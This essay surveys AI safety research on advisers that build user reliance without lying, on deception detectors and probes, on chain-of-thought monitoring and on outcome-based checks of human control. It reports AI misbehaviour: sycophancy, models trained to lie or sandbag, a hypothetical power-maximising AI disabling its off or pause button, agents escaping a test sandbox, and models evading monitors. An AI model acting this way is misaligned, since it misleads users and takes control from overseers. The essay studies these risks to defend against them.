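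### An adviser that never says anything false

Each message in this model is defined by the action it recommends, the approval it earns and the reliance it builds. The model doesn't include whether a message is true, so the adviser could tell the truth in all 64 rounds and end up with the same influence. It can even build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do, in which case neither checking for lies nor checking what each message changes would reveal the problem.

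Real advisers might well build reliance with falsehoods, since flattery is often untrue, and a deception detector could catch those. If an adviser deliberately planned 64 rounds of reliance-building and hid the plan from its user, a tool that reads the model's internal activity might find it. But the equations describe only which sequence of messages earns the most approval, and training that rewards approval could produce the same sequence as a habit, without the adviser planning ahead. Oberman regards sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they like to hear, as the form this incentive already takes. If the reliance-building is only a habit, the clearest evidence would be the user's rising reliance, which an observer could measure without looking inside the model.

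### What a launch check, a cap and a reset can limit

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser says. Suppose a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard one. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, the person can count on only 1 − ε per round, where ε is their reliance on the adviser. Once reliance reaches 0.47, they can count on only about 0.53. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would get the full value of 1 but could still guarantee only 0.53, because they would be just as reliant if the adviser switched to recommending the easy task.

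A developer might measure reliance before launch, find it near zero, and certify that no message can shift the user's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes this test, because advice can only change the part of the user's behaviour that follows it. As reliance rises, so does the permitted shift. In the two-task example, Oberman proves that for any starting reliance below full and any loss below total, a patient enough adviser will cause a greater loss while passing the test at every step. Large losses won't necessarily occur in every deployment, but a certificate that doesn't account for how long the relationship lasts puts no useful limit on them.

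A fixed cap on reliance limits the loss, provided the conversation can't change the cap. For example, a hospital could require its nurses to triage half of their patients without seeing the AI's ranking. In the two-task example, a cap of 50% guarantees the person at least half the value of every round. The general bound is weaker because one bad decision can spoil many later ones. When γ is 0.9, a person can gain at most 10 over the whole relationship, and even a 5% cap allows a loss of up to 5. A cap restricts good advice as well as bad, and an adviser may still have reason to build reliance up to the cap.

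Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive, as in the 15-round sessions, but a session length that is safe for one adviser may be unsafe for another. If each message gained influence over a fifth of the user's remaining behaviour instead of a hundredth, investing would benefit the adviser even in a two-round session. This also assumes the reset lowers the user's reliance. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't remove the user's habit of not checking its advice. If that habit carries over and the adviser earns rewards across many sessions, the incentive can return.

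Neither measure reverses harm already done. In another of the paper's examples, a person starts in a good situation and can fall into a bad one with no way out. If the adviser always steers towards the bad one and a cap holds reliance at 10%, the chance that the person is still in the good situation shrinks by a tenth every round, to about 12% after 20 rounds. The measures don't restore lost skill either. The model's baseline is the unaided person at the start, so resetting reliance to zero might return decisions to someone who has forgotten how to make them.

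### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The model has one user and one adviser, so it leaves out institutions that set a cap for their staff. The people who run an institution also use AI, and they may raise the cap as their own reliance grows. The user in the model either obeys a message or does what they had already intended. This excludes someone who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. A person who uses advice this way may lose less than the bounds suggest.

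The model's weakest assumption is that reliant users rate answers more highly. If they didn't, α would be zero and no adviser would have a reason to invest. The result also depends heavily on δ, the rate at which reliance fades, which is zero in the main example. If a tenth of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to 1 and no adviser would be patient enough, however long the relationship lasted. Reliance in the model also doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so a user keeps following an adviser that is always wrong. Oberman defends this as a deliberate worst case, which is reasonable for judging a safeguard but makes the model a poor forecast of how a business would treat a bad product.

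### Reliance that grows because the advice is good

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about quality. The AI in its model has no goal or reward and doesn't communicate. A person does some tasks alone and delegates the rest, delegating more when the AI's work is better than their own and less when it is worse. The person's skill grows with practice and fades without it, as some experiments on AI-assisted writing, programming and mathematics suggest.

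If a person delegates a fixed share of tasks to an AI, their skill settles at a single level. On a scale from 0 to 1, with fading set twice as strong as learning, someone who always delegates 30% of their tasks ends up at about 0.54. If the share responds to results, the person either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or loses the skill and delegates everything. Small differences at the start can decide which happens. When the person and the AI both begin with a skill of 0.5, the person loses the skill if they initially delegate more than a third of their tasks. When both begin at 0.8, the threshold is a ninth. For any given person, a better AI lowers the threshold, so more people end up without the skill.

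Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse than if they had never had it, although the AI may improve their work at first. This shortfall is permanent if the person loses their skill, but otherwise it shrinks away over time. The better the AI is, the longer the apparent gain can last, so a manager watching the quality of finished work might be pleased for a long time. Outcome-based assessment would therefore need to include tests of what people can do without the AI. In this model, a fixed limit on delegation also keeps people in practice, an advantage it lacks in Oberman's model.

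In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, so someone who loses all of a skill never regains it, even after the AI is gone. That result comes from how the equation is written. In practice, a nurse who has forgotten how to triage can learn from a colleague who hasn't, so a hospital would lose the skill for good only if it had no such colleague and could not hire one.

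People would also keep more of their independence if AI systems were easy to check. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as a decision to monitor an AI system less, and it recommends that policymakers keep the cost of monitoring low.

### An AI that tries to increase human power

If an AI that pursues approval can erode human power, a developer might make human power the AI's goal instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents such an objective. The AI estimates a person's chance of reaching each of many possible goals, without trying to guess which ones the person wants. It squares these chances, so that reliable options count for more, and adds them up. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, scores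 1. When the AI combines different people's scores, no gain for someone who already has a choice between two certain outcomes can make up for taking away another person's last such choice.

The AI maximises this measure "softly", favouring actions with high scores without always taking the highest. Heitzig and Potham do this because any measure of power will leave something out, and maximising it fully could be disastrous for whatever is missing. They tested the objective in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go. From their analysis, they also predict that such an AI would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action and avoid overwhelming people with options.

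An AI designed to help people reach their goals could have harmful side effects. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. It would generally disable a button that destroyed it, since it could not help anyone afterwards, and might disable its pause button if it considered itself very empowering. It could also become more powerful than the people it served, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Developers would have to add something to discourage dependence, such as making the AI plan as if it might one day start acting at random.

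These predictions are a good argument for treating deception as the top safety priority, because an AI designed to protect human power could deceive people in order to protect it, and an overseer would want to know. The predictions also suggest that a developer who gives an AI this objective should keep the off switch beyond the AI's control.

### The race between oversight and misbehaviour

Hidden misbehaviour matters much more in a model from EleutherAI, an AI research group. The model divides the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Uncooperative labour does things a better audit would flag and tends to pass the same habits on to later systems. Cooperative labour produces some uncooperative labour by accident. Developers and cooperative systems find and fix some of the misbehaviour, while uncooperative systems work on evading detection.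 AI development also becomes harder to monitor as it grows, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Monitors at AI companies flag roughly 2.5% of behaviour. EleutherAI's researchers assume this is half of the true amount, so they start the uncooperative share of behaviour at 5%. On their central estimates, the share eventually settles at about 25%. They treat anything above 10% as high risk, though they call that threshold somewhat arbitrary. Either tripling the amount of monitoring or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Even extremely fast fixing could not bring it much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found.

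Observed misbehaviour is a useful but imperfect warning. Across many sets of plausible values for the model, 35% of the resulting futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much as people to building AI. But every good path had a bad one that looked almost the same, so a lack of observed misbehaviour could never prove that things were going well.

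This is a quantitative case for spending more on detection, but many of its inputs are guesses. The researchers assume that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring, and say they have no strong reason to prefer 2 to 10. They also treat all the misbehaviour companies now observe as self-reproducing, although most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would be about 1.5%. Success in this model means that AI developers keep cooperative systems. The model leaves out what happens to a user who relies more and more on one of them.

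### When delegation helps people cooperate

Some models support delegation, starting from an experiment with a collective-risk dilemma. In this game, members of a group each decide how much to pay towards a shared target, and may all lose what they have left if the group falls short. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) found that people cooperated more when they let an artificial agent play for them.

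*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on when people make mistakes. In its simulated game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If they fail, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses their remaining units. People who play directly can make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make one only beforehand, by choosing or programming the wrong agent, which then carries out its strategy perfectly. Successful strategies spread through the population as players copy one another.

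Groups that chose ready-made agents reached the target more often than groups that played directly, as long as the chance of a mistake stayed below about 45%. For groups that programmed their own agents, the advantage ended at about 16%. Even a somewhat misaligned delegate can therefore be better than none. When delegation was optional, ready-made agents remained the more common choice until the chance of a mistake reached about 38%.

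Delegation helps in this game largely because it stops people from panicking halfway through and ending their contributions when they see others hold back. But an inability to change course also makes a misaligned AI hard to remove. It does little harm in this game because the game ends after ten rounds, the agents follow simple rules that the players picked, and nobody loses a skill in the meantime. A hospital that hands over its rosters to an AI does so with no set end date.

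Experiments have also found drawbacks, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. When participants delegated their decisions in the collective-risk game, some ended up with much more than others, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. In other studies, people exploited artificial partners they expected to be cooperative, and cheated more when a machine could cheat for them. When people cheated this way, the dishonesty began with them, so a detector for hidden goals in the AI might find none.

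### What the equations can contribute to a research budget

Oberman's theorem provides a counterexample to the claim that an AI must deceive people to gain influence over them. This is enough to refute the claim, even if the theorem's numbers describe no real product. The theorem doesn't show how often AI will gain influence without deception. Comparing these models also can't determine how to divide research money, because each leaves out the danger that another describes. Oberman's adviser has no monitor to evade, while EleutherAI's monitors have no users who are losing the ability to judge.

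The equations are more useful for deciding what to measure. To estimate α, a company could show the same answers to heavy and light users and compare their ratings. To measure how quickly reliance fades, it could ask some users to go without the assistant for a few weeks, then see how often they follow its advice when they return. If most of their reliance had faded, long relationships with an adviser would be much less worrying than the main example suggests. If almost none had faded, a safety test made up of short conversations would miss the problem, and a hospital that measured its staff's reliance only once, before launch, would need to measure it every few months.

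## Tests of deception detectors and the case for keeping them

Researchers can measure how much people rely on an AI system by watching those people, but to find out whether the system is deceiving them, researchers have to examine the system itself. They can examine its answers, the reasoning it writes before answering, and its internal activity, and detectors exist for all three. These detectors do fairly well when researchers have told a model to lie and much worse when training has taught it to. If a system hides nothing, they have no deception to detect.

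### Answers, reasoning and internal activity

An investigator can check a model's answers with little special access, by comparing them with known facts, looking for contradictions or asking follow-up questions. The follow-up questions need not concern the lie. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked models unrelated yes-or-no questions and measured how strongly each model leaned towards yes or no. The pattern gave some indication of whether the model had just lied.

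Many current models also work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a person or a second AI can read it for signs of a plan to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this monitoring alongside other methods. They warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile enough for developers' design decisions to break it.

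Internal activity is harder to read than output, but researchers study it, usually with linear probes, because a system that carefully controls its output may have less control over what happens inside it.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

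s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A higher score s means that the activity looks more like lying. To choose the weights, researchers label examples as honest or deceptive. They convert each example's score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjust the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the score is 2.5 and the probability of a lie is about 92%.

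The best-known probe of this kind comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They placed each of a set of true factual statements after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe had to learn from how the instruction changed the model's activity. To classify a new answer, the probe averages the scores of the answer's tokens and flags the answer if the average passes a threshold. The researchers intended the threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers.

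They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens pooled from all the ordinary answers, but the probe judges an answer by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

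That is still useful, but less so than it sounds. If the imaginary hospital group's system wrote 10,000 messages a day and ten of them were deceptive, the probe would catch about seven and would also flag about 100 honest ones. Staff who investigated every alarm would find one lie in every 15 messages they checked. An auditor might accept that ratio, but the board could not conclude from a day with few alarms that the system was honest.

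Two other scores appear in most tests of detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it lets through. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. On both, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector nearly always rates honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

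### Models that learned to lie in training

Most tests of deception detectors use models that researchers have instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues built a large test of this kind from trivia questions. They wrote 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without either kind of prompt. They tried four detectors on 31 openly available models, and every detector did better on more capable models. This is mildly encouraging, since more capable models' lies might have been harder to detect. However, nobody had asked these models to hide their lies from someone reading their reasoning.

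A scheming model, however, would lie without a prompt telling it to. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to keep a secret. One type invents academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another does badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages. A third assumes that every user is female. When a user asks this model to translate a remark about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, and its written reasoning gives the user's sex as the reason. But when the user asks outright whether it believes they are male or female, it replies that it has no information.

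The reasoning matters because these researchers count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model that has just learned to produce a sentence might have no contrary belief for a detector to find. They reviewed seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some published successes and failures of lie detectors may therefore not have involved lies.

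On the newly trained liars, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. If its false alarms had stayed at 1%, a score of 0.52 would mean it caught about one lie in 20. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carried some information about lying, but the old threshold barely separated lies from honest answers. The method of unrelated questions fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers yes or no to "did you lie?", kept more of its accuracy, falling from 0.81 to 0.65.

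A second AI that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. Its score was high partly because the researchers had kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed. The result shows that an AI can spot a lie when the lying AI writes down what it is doing, which is useful as long as lying AIs continue to do so.

Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach for a lie detector to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". They still find it plausible that detectors can help auditors as one tool among several. For that purpose, a detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, could still lead an auditor to the right transcript.

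### What counts as an example of deception

To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome.

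Much apparent deception may be habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a model that researchers rewarded for handling loan applications in a way that favoured some nationalities. It learned to summarise applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. The model might have planned to mislead whoever read the summaries, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. We can't tell which from the summaries alone, and a detector of strategic deception should flag the model only if it planned to mislead.

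Role-play causes another problem. In one widely used test, a model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also wrote stage directions about its own posture and expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely write such a prompt, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, so Gemini may have been sincerely mistaken.

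Using a model's written reasoning to label the examples would avoid some of this doubt. But the test would then contain only deception that the model writes down, and developers most need to catch deception that is missing from the written reasoning.

### Probes that confuse obedience with honesty

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) shows what can go wrong when the training examples are too simple. The researchers had three models answer factual questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They then tested eight earlier probes on the resulting 8,916 answers.

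At first most of the probes looked good. But every true answer had followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one an instruction to play a character, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. The researchers then placed both answers after the same role-play instruction. In a further test, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and offered the model's answer as either "(13)" or "[11]". The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. The AUROC scores of four probes on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, were as follows:

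| How researchers trained the probe | Different instructions for true and false answers | Same role-play instruction for both | Wrong answer obeys the formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Short stories with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up question | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
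| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the formatting test. They had apparently learned to detect obedience, because honest answers in their training data were usually also obedient. This would make them unreliable on the hospital system, which does exactly what its contract requires.

The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid the confusion. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because its training included similar conflicts, but its 0.98 on the role-play answers is a real advance. The researchers still call current probes "far from reliable". Their models had at most 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the leading systems. Other confusions also seem to remain undiscovered, since on another model the "did you lie?" probe was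 nearly perfect in all the tests for known confusions but scored 0.17 on the role-play answers.

Smith and colleagues might object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its false answers as lies because, in practice, they misinform users whatever the cause. The objection doesn't apply to the formatting test, where the model isn't playing a character.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

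With internal probes in this state, developers depend heavily on reading what models write. In the usual arrangement, which AISI describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. By May 2026, AISI had drawn on 25 expert interviews to map how this kind of oversight could degrade, and it introduced the findings in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Its researchers have since tested new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

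One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. In 2025, Smith and colleagues noted that models were much less capable when they couldn't write out their thoughts. By December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed problems that would take about six minutes. This ability lets a model do more of its work where someone reading its reasoning can't see it, though solving a problem silently isn't scheming. Recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones when researchers told them to try.

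AISI still finds monitoring useful, and an incident in July 2026 suggests why. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI has an interest in claiming that it already has the remedy, but a day's warning would have been very useful.

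Probes can also work well on narrower tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The company, which sells tools for reading models' internal activity, has built probes that detect the signal in real time. Developers also can't rely on training to eliminate scheming. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, studied training against it in 2025. Smith and colleagues cite the study as evidence that modern training doesn't reduce the rate of scheming to zero.

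Cooney and colleagues also argue for continuing to pursue the strong hope. Auditors who catch a model in a single dangerous act may be unable to tell whether it was a mistake that won't recur. Evidence that the model knew it had a harmful goal would give them much better reason to expect more such acts. A model would probably have to be aware of its goal in many different situations to carry out a long, coherent plan without being caught, so a detector would have many chances to find that awareness. Measuring outcomes could not give the same warning before the plan succeeded.

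### A perfect detector at the hospital

Suppose that researchers solved all these problems and gave the hospital group a perfect detector, which raises an alarm if and only if the scheduling system tries to create a false belief. The board switches it on in the second year. It raises no alarm, because the throughput figures are correct, the system ranks patients as its target requires, and nobody has asked it what happens to chronically ill patients at home.

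How much a silent detector should reassure the board depends on how much of its worry was about scheming. Suppose the board saw a 5% chance that the system was scheming, a 20% chance that it was openly doing serious harm, and a 75% chance that it was fine. A silent detector rules out scheming, and the other chances rise in proportion. The chance of open harm becomes 20 in 95, or about 21%, which is now the total chance of trouble, down from 25%.

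A board that thought scheming much more likely than open harm would have learned far more when the detector found nothing. People who expect any successful takeover to require concealment would start from such estimates, and for them that result would be very good news. Those who work on deception also have several answers for a board that would not start from those estimates.

### Leaving open harm to other people

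Some researchers define their subject to exclude open harm. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith limited himself to AI systems that go rogue and disempower humanity in an event everyone would recognise as a catastrophe. He said he wasn't talking about gradual disempowerment.

Carlsmith's own examples fit poorly within that limit. He argued that AI could take over without any single system ruling the world, much as people disempowered chimpanzees without coordinating to do so. He agreed with an audience member that there was no single event in which humans rose up against chimpanzees. He also compared a powerful AI with an employee who could take the company's money in countless ways, some of which wouldn't involve lying. He worries that the further AI systems surpass people, the more of these options they will have.

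A researcher can reasonably narrow a subject, and Carlsmith acknowledges that there are many other problems to worry about. But narrowing the subject doesn't help someone who has to decide which problems to fund.

Smith and colleagues give a better reason for a similar limit. They leave out deception that isn't strategic, such as a chatbot flattering its users, because developers can measure that behaviour and change the training. A system that strategically deceives its developers might work against the measurement, so it needs a special detector. This division is sensible, but it depends on someone measuring the behaviour. Developers know that flattery is a problem and have tests for it, whereas the hospital group had no test for what happened to long-stay patients because nobody there had thought of it as a problem. The three researchers' reasoning therefore supports paying to measure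 outcomes.

### Getting a system to report what it expects

A second reply is that an honest system would tell the board about the harm if asked. This is the aim of eliciting latent knowledge, which is difficult because of the way people train systems to answer.

Suppose the hospital group trains its system to answer questions about patients and rewards every answer that its doctors judge correct. The system could earn the full reward by reporting its own forecasts, or by working out what a doctor would conclude from the records and reporting that. Both methods give the same answers wherever the doctors can check them. They differ only where the system's forecasts are better than the doctors' judgement, which is where the board most needs those forecasts. A system that reports what a doctor would conclude isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a detector of deceptive intent might not flag it.

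Probes offer one way to tell the habits apart, since they look for what the model believes rather than what it says. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues built can recover a model's usual view that the Earth orbits the Sun while the model is playing an ancient astronomer who denies it. This is a simple example of what the hospital would need. But the board wants to know how many of several thousand patients will get worse under an untried rule, and there is no agreed answer against which to test the probe. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity. To prove that a lie detector works, researchers must first establish what a model believes, which is already a form of lie detection.

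Honesty also has limits as a source of information. Cooney and colleagues think training could probably produce a model with harmful goals that even an honest model wouldn't be aware enough of to report. A truthful forecast of every side effect would also be very long. An honest scheduling system might list hundreds of groups whose waiting times it expected to change, and the board would still have to decide which changes mattered.

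When an institution questions its AI system may matter as much as how good the answer is. In the first year, while the hospital still employed its roster clerks, an honest answer could have led the board to change the contract. By the fifth year the board could no longer manage without the system, so the same answer would have changed nothing. Eliciting latent knowledge could therefore do a lot for institutions that depend too much on AI, provided they ask early and keep the ability to act. The board could start now by regularly asking the system which patients it predicts will do worse because of its decisions. The answer might be unreliable, but a doctor could check it against the records.

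### When the system keeps the records

People who would put honesty first can also argue that measuring outcomes depends on detecting deception. By the fifth year, the hospital's AI writes the patient notes, codes the diagnoses and compiles the readmission rates. If it's dishonest, the figures that pass through it can't be trusted.

This is right about any figure that only the system produces. But the board also gets information from other sources, such as death certificates and complaints from families, and people can expose a large falsehood with a small check. Suppose the system reports that 5% of discharged patients return within a month, when the true rate is 15%. If a nurse telephoned 200 former patients at random, the report would lead her to expect about 10 who had returned, but she would find about 30, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance.

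Small falsehoods are much harder to catch. If the true rate were 6%, the nurse would need to reach about 4,000 patients to have a good chance of noticing. A cautious system could keep its falsehoods that small on hundreds of measures at once, and the board would have to rely on a detector or do without an answer. A system that controlled the telephone lines or wrote the call list would defeat even the simple check.

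So outcome measures need some protection from dishonest systems, but they also supply real cases for testing deception detectors. When the nurse's count contradicts the official figure, an investigator can examine what the system wrote, and what happened inside it, on the day it compiled the report. The discrepancy might turn out to come from an error or a habit instead of a plan. Smith and colleagues would still consider such cases valuable, because so many of the existing ones come from role-play.

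### Watching for more than lies

The remaining reply is to broaden what detectors look for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) takes this approach, defining monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions and outputs, what it is doing and whether it is "functioning as intended". Its examples of things to detect include mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. The weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe is also broader, since the goal is to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes.

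A broader monitor would have a better chance at the hospital. It might, for instance, flag that the system's reasoning mentions long-stay patients mainly as an obstacle to its target. But someone must first specify what counts as a problem, and "functioning as intended" is not an adequate standard here. The board intended to raise throughput and the system raised it, so by that standard there was nothing to report until someone asked what purpose throughput was meant to serve.

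Goodfire's result raises the same question in a testable form. Raising throughput by disfavouring the patients who take longest is arguably reward hacking, because the board wanted healthier patients. The probe would help if the internal signal appeared whenever a system departed from what people really wanted, but not if it appeared only when the system departed from what they had told it to do. Researchers could train two models on the same flawed target, tell only one of them what the target was meant to achieve, and see whether the signal appeared in both. The outcome would show how much of the work on deception applies to harm that nobody is hiding.

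### When proof of honesty speeds up delegation

Even a correct finding that a system is honest could do harm, because people would trust the system with more authority. A hospital board that distrusts its scheduling system has a reason to keep nurses in charge of triage. Once a detector finds the system honest, the board loses that reason, and managers who want to extend the system's authority can cite the finding. The system's good behaviour would have the same effect without a detector, because people become careful with colleagues who have let them down, and an assistant that is always helpful and truthful gives them no reason to be careful.

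Some visible risk can keep people alert. When the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman removed the signs and signals from a busy junction in Drachten, drivers slowed down and looked at one another, and accidents fell. Training AI systems to betray users now and then would, in principle, apply the same idea, but no company facing competition and legal liability would do it, and in a hospital the betrayals would injure people. The comparison is also weak because a driver can see a lorry coming, whereas a board that receives accurate and pleasing figures every week sees no sign of danger. Random betrayals would teach the board nothing about the harm that its own target was doing. Switching an honest system off for an hour without notice would keep staff more alert and do less harm. Netflix does this with parts of its own service to test whether the rest will cope.

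Whether a certificate does more good than harm depends on how bad scheming would be compared with open harm. If scheming would do ten times as much damage, the board's earlier estimates put the expected damage before the test at 0.05 × 10 + 0.20 × 1, or 0.70. After a perfect detector has found nothing, it is 0.21. The board could then extend the system's authority until open harm did three times as much damage and still be better off than before the test. If scheming would do no more damage than open harm, the expected damage falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, and an extension that raised the expected damage by a fifth would cancel the gain.

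These figures assume a detector that never misses a lie. The probes of 2026 miss some, so the board would gain less from a clean result, but its managers might be just as eager to act on it. A developer that offers such a result could state what its detector looked for, how many lies of a known kind it misses, and that it did not examine what happens to patients after they go home.

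## Measuring outcomes instead of intent

A hospital can track what happens to patients after they go home without knowing its AI's goals. Outcome-based assessment measures only effects, including who can still make decisions, so two systems that do the same damage get the same result, even if one lied and the other faithfully followed a bad target. The method therefore suits a misaligned AI that hides nothing. However, most of the evidence so far is about proxies for human control, such as how often people approve an AI's actions, rather than control itself.

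### Four steps, with invented figures

An assessor first chooses a decision that people should still control and sets a baseline by measuring how well people controlled it before the AI arrived. The assessor then picks an indicator, a number that would change if control weakened, and decides in advance what level will trigger a particular response.

In an invented example, a city office rules on 10,000 applications for disability benefit each month. An AI recommends granting or refusing each application, and a caseworker has to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. The council wants caseworkers to control who gets the benefit.

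The easiest indicator is the approval rate. Caseworkers approve 99% of the month's 10,000 recommendations and reject the other 100. The rate would be the same whether the AI made 100 mistakes and they caught them all, or it made 1,000 and they rejected 100 files at random. So the office mixes in 100 recommendations that senior staff know are wrong. The caseworkers catch only 40 of them.

The office can now estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose senior staff check the 100 real rejections and agree with 80. If caseworkers catch 40% of real errors, as they do with planted ones, those 80 came from a total of about 200. The other 120 took effect. More would have taken effect if real errors were harder to spot than planted ones.

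Before the AI arrived, caseworkers took the same test on recommendations by junior colleagues and caught 70 errors out of 100. The office decided then that if the figure fell below 60, caseworkers would decide half of all files without seeing the AI's recommendation until they passed again. Reviewers who still caught 70% of errors on average would score below 60 by chance in only about 1% of tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain a score of 40. Setting the threshold early matters because managers who have come to depend on the AI will be tempted to accept 40.

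Control includes being able to change decisions as well as catch errors. The council could change the rules, for instance by counting a new illness as a disability, and check whether the next month's decisions changed as it intended.

### People who approve nearly everything

Software developers have worked under a similar arrangement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users to approve its actions one by one. They approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone couldn't show whether users were checking them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers therefore replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

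Real users might do better, since the testers weren't protecting their own files. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions. That check did much better in the same test, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The change may well have made programming safer, but it also moved another decision from people to a machine. A benefits office with a poor catch rate could face the same choice between retraining its caseworkers and handing their checking to a second AI. Either might reduce errors, but only retraining would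 keep the caseworkers in control. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance what the response will be, as well as the level that triggers it.

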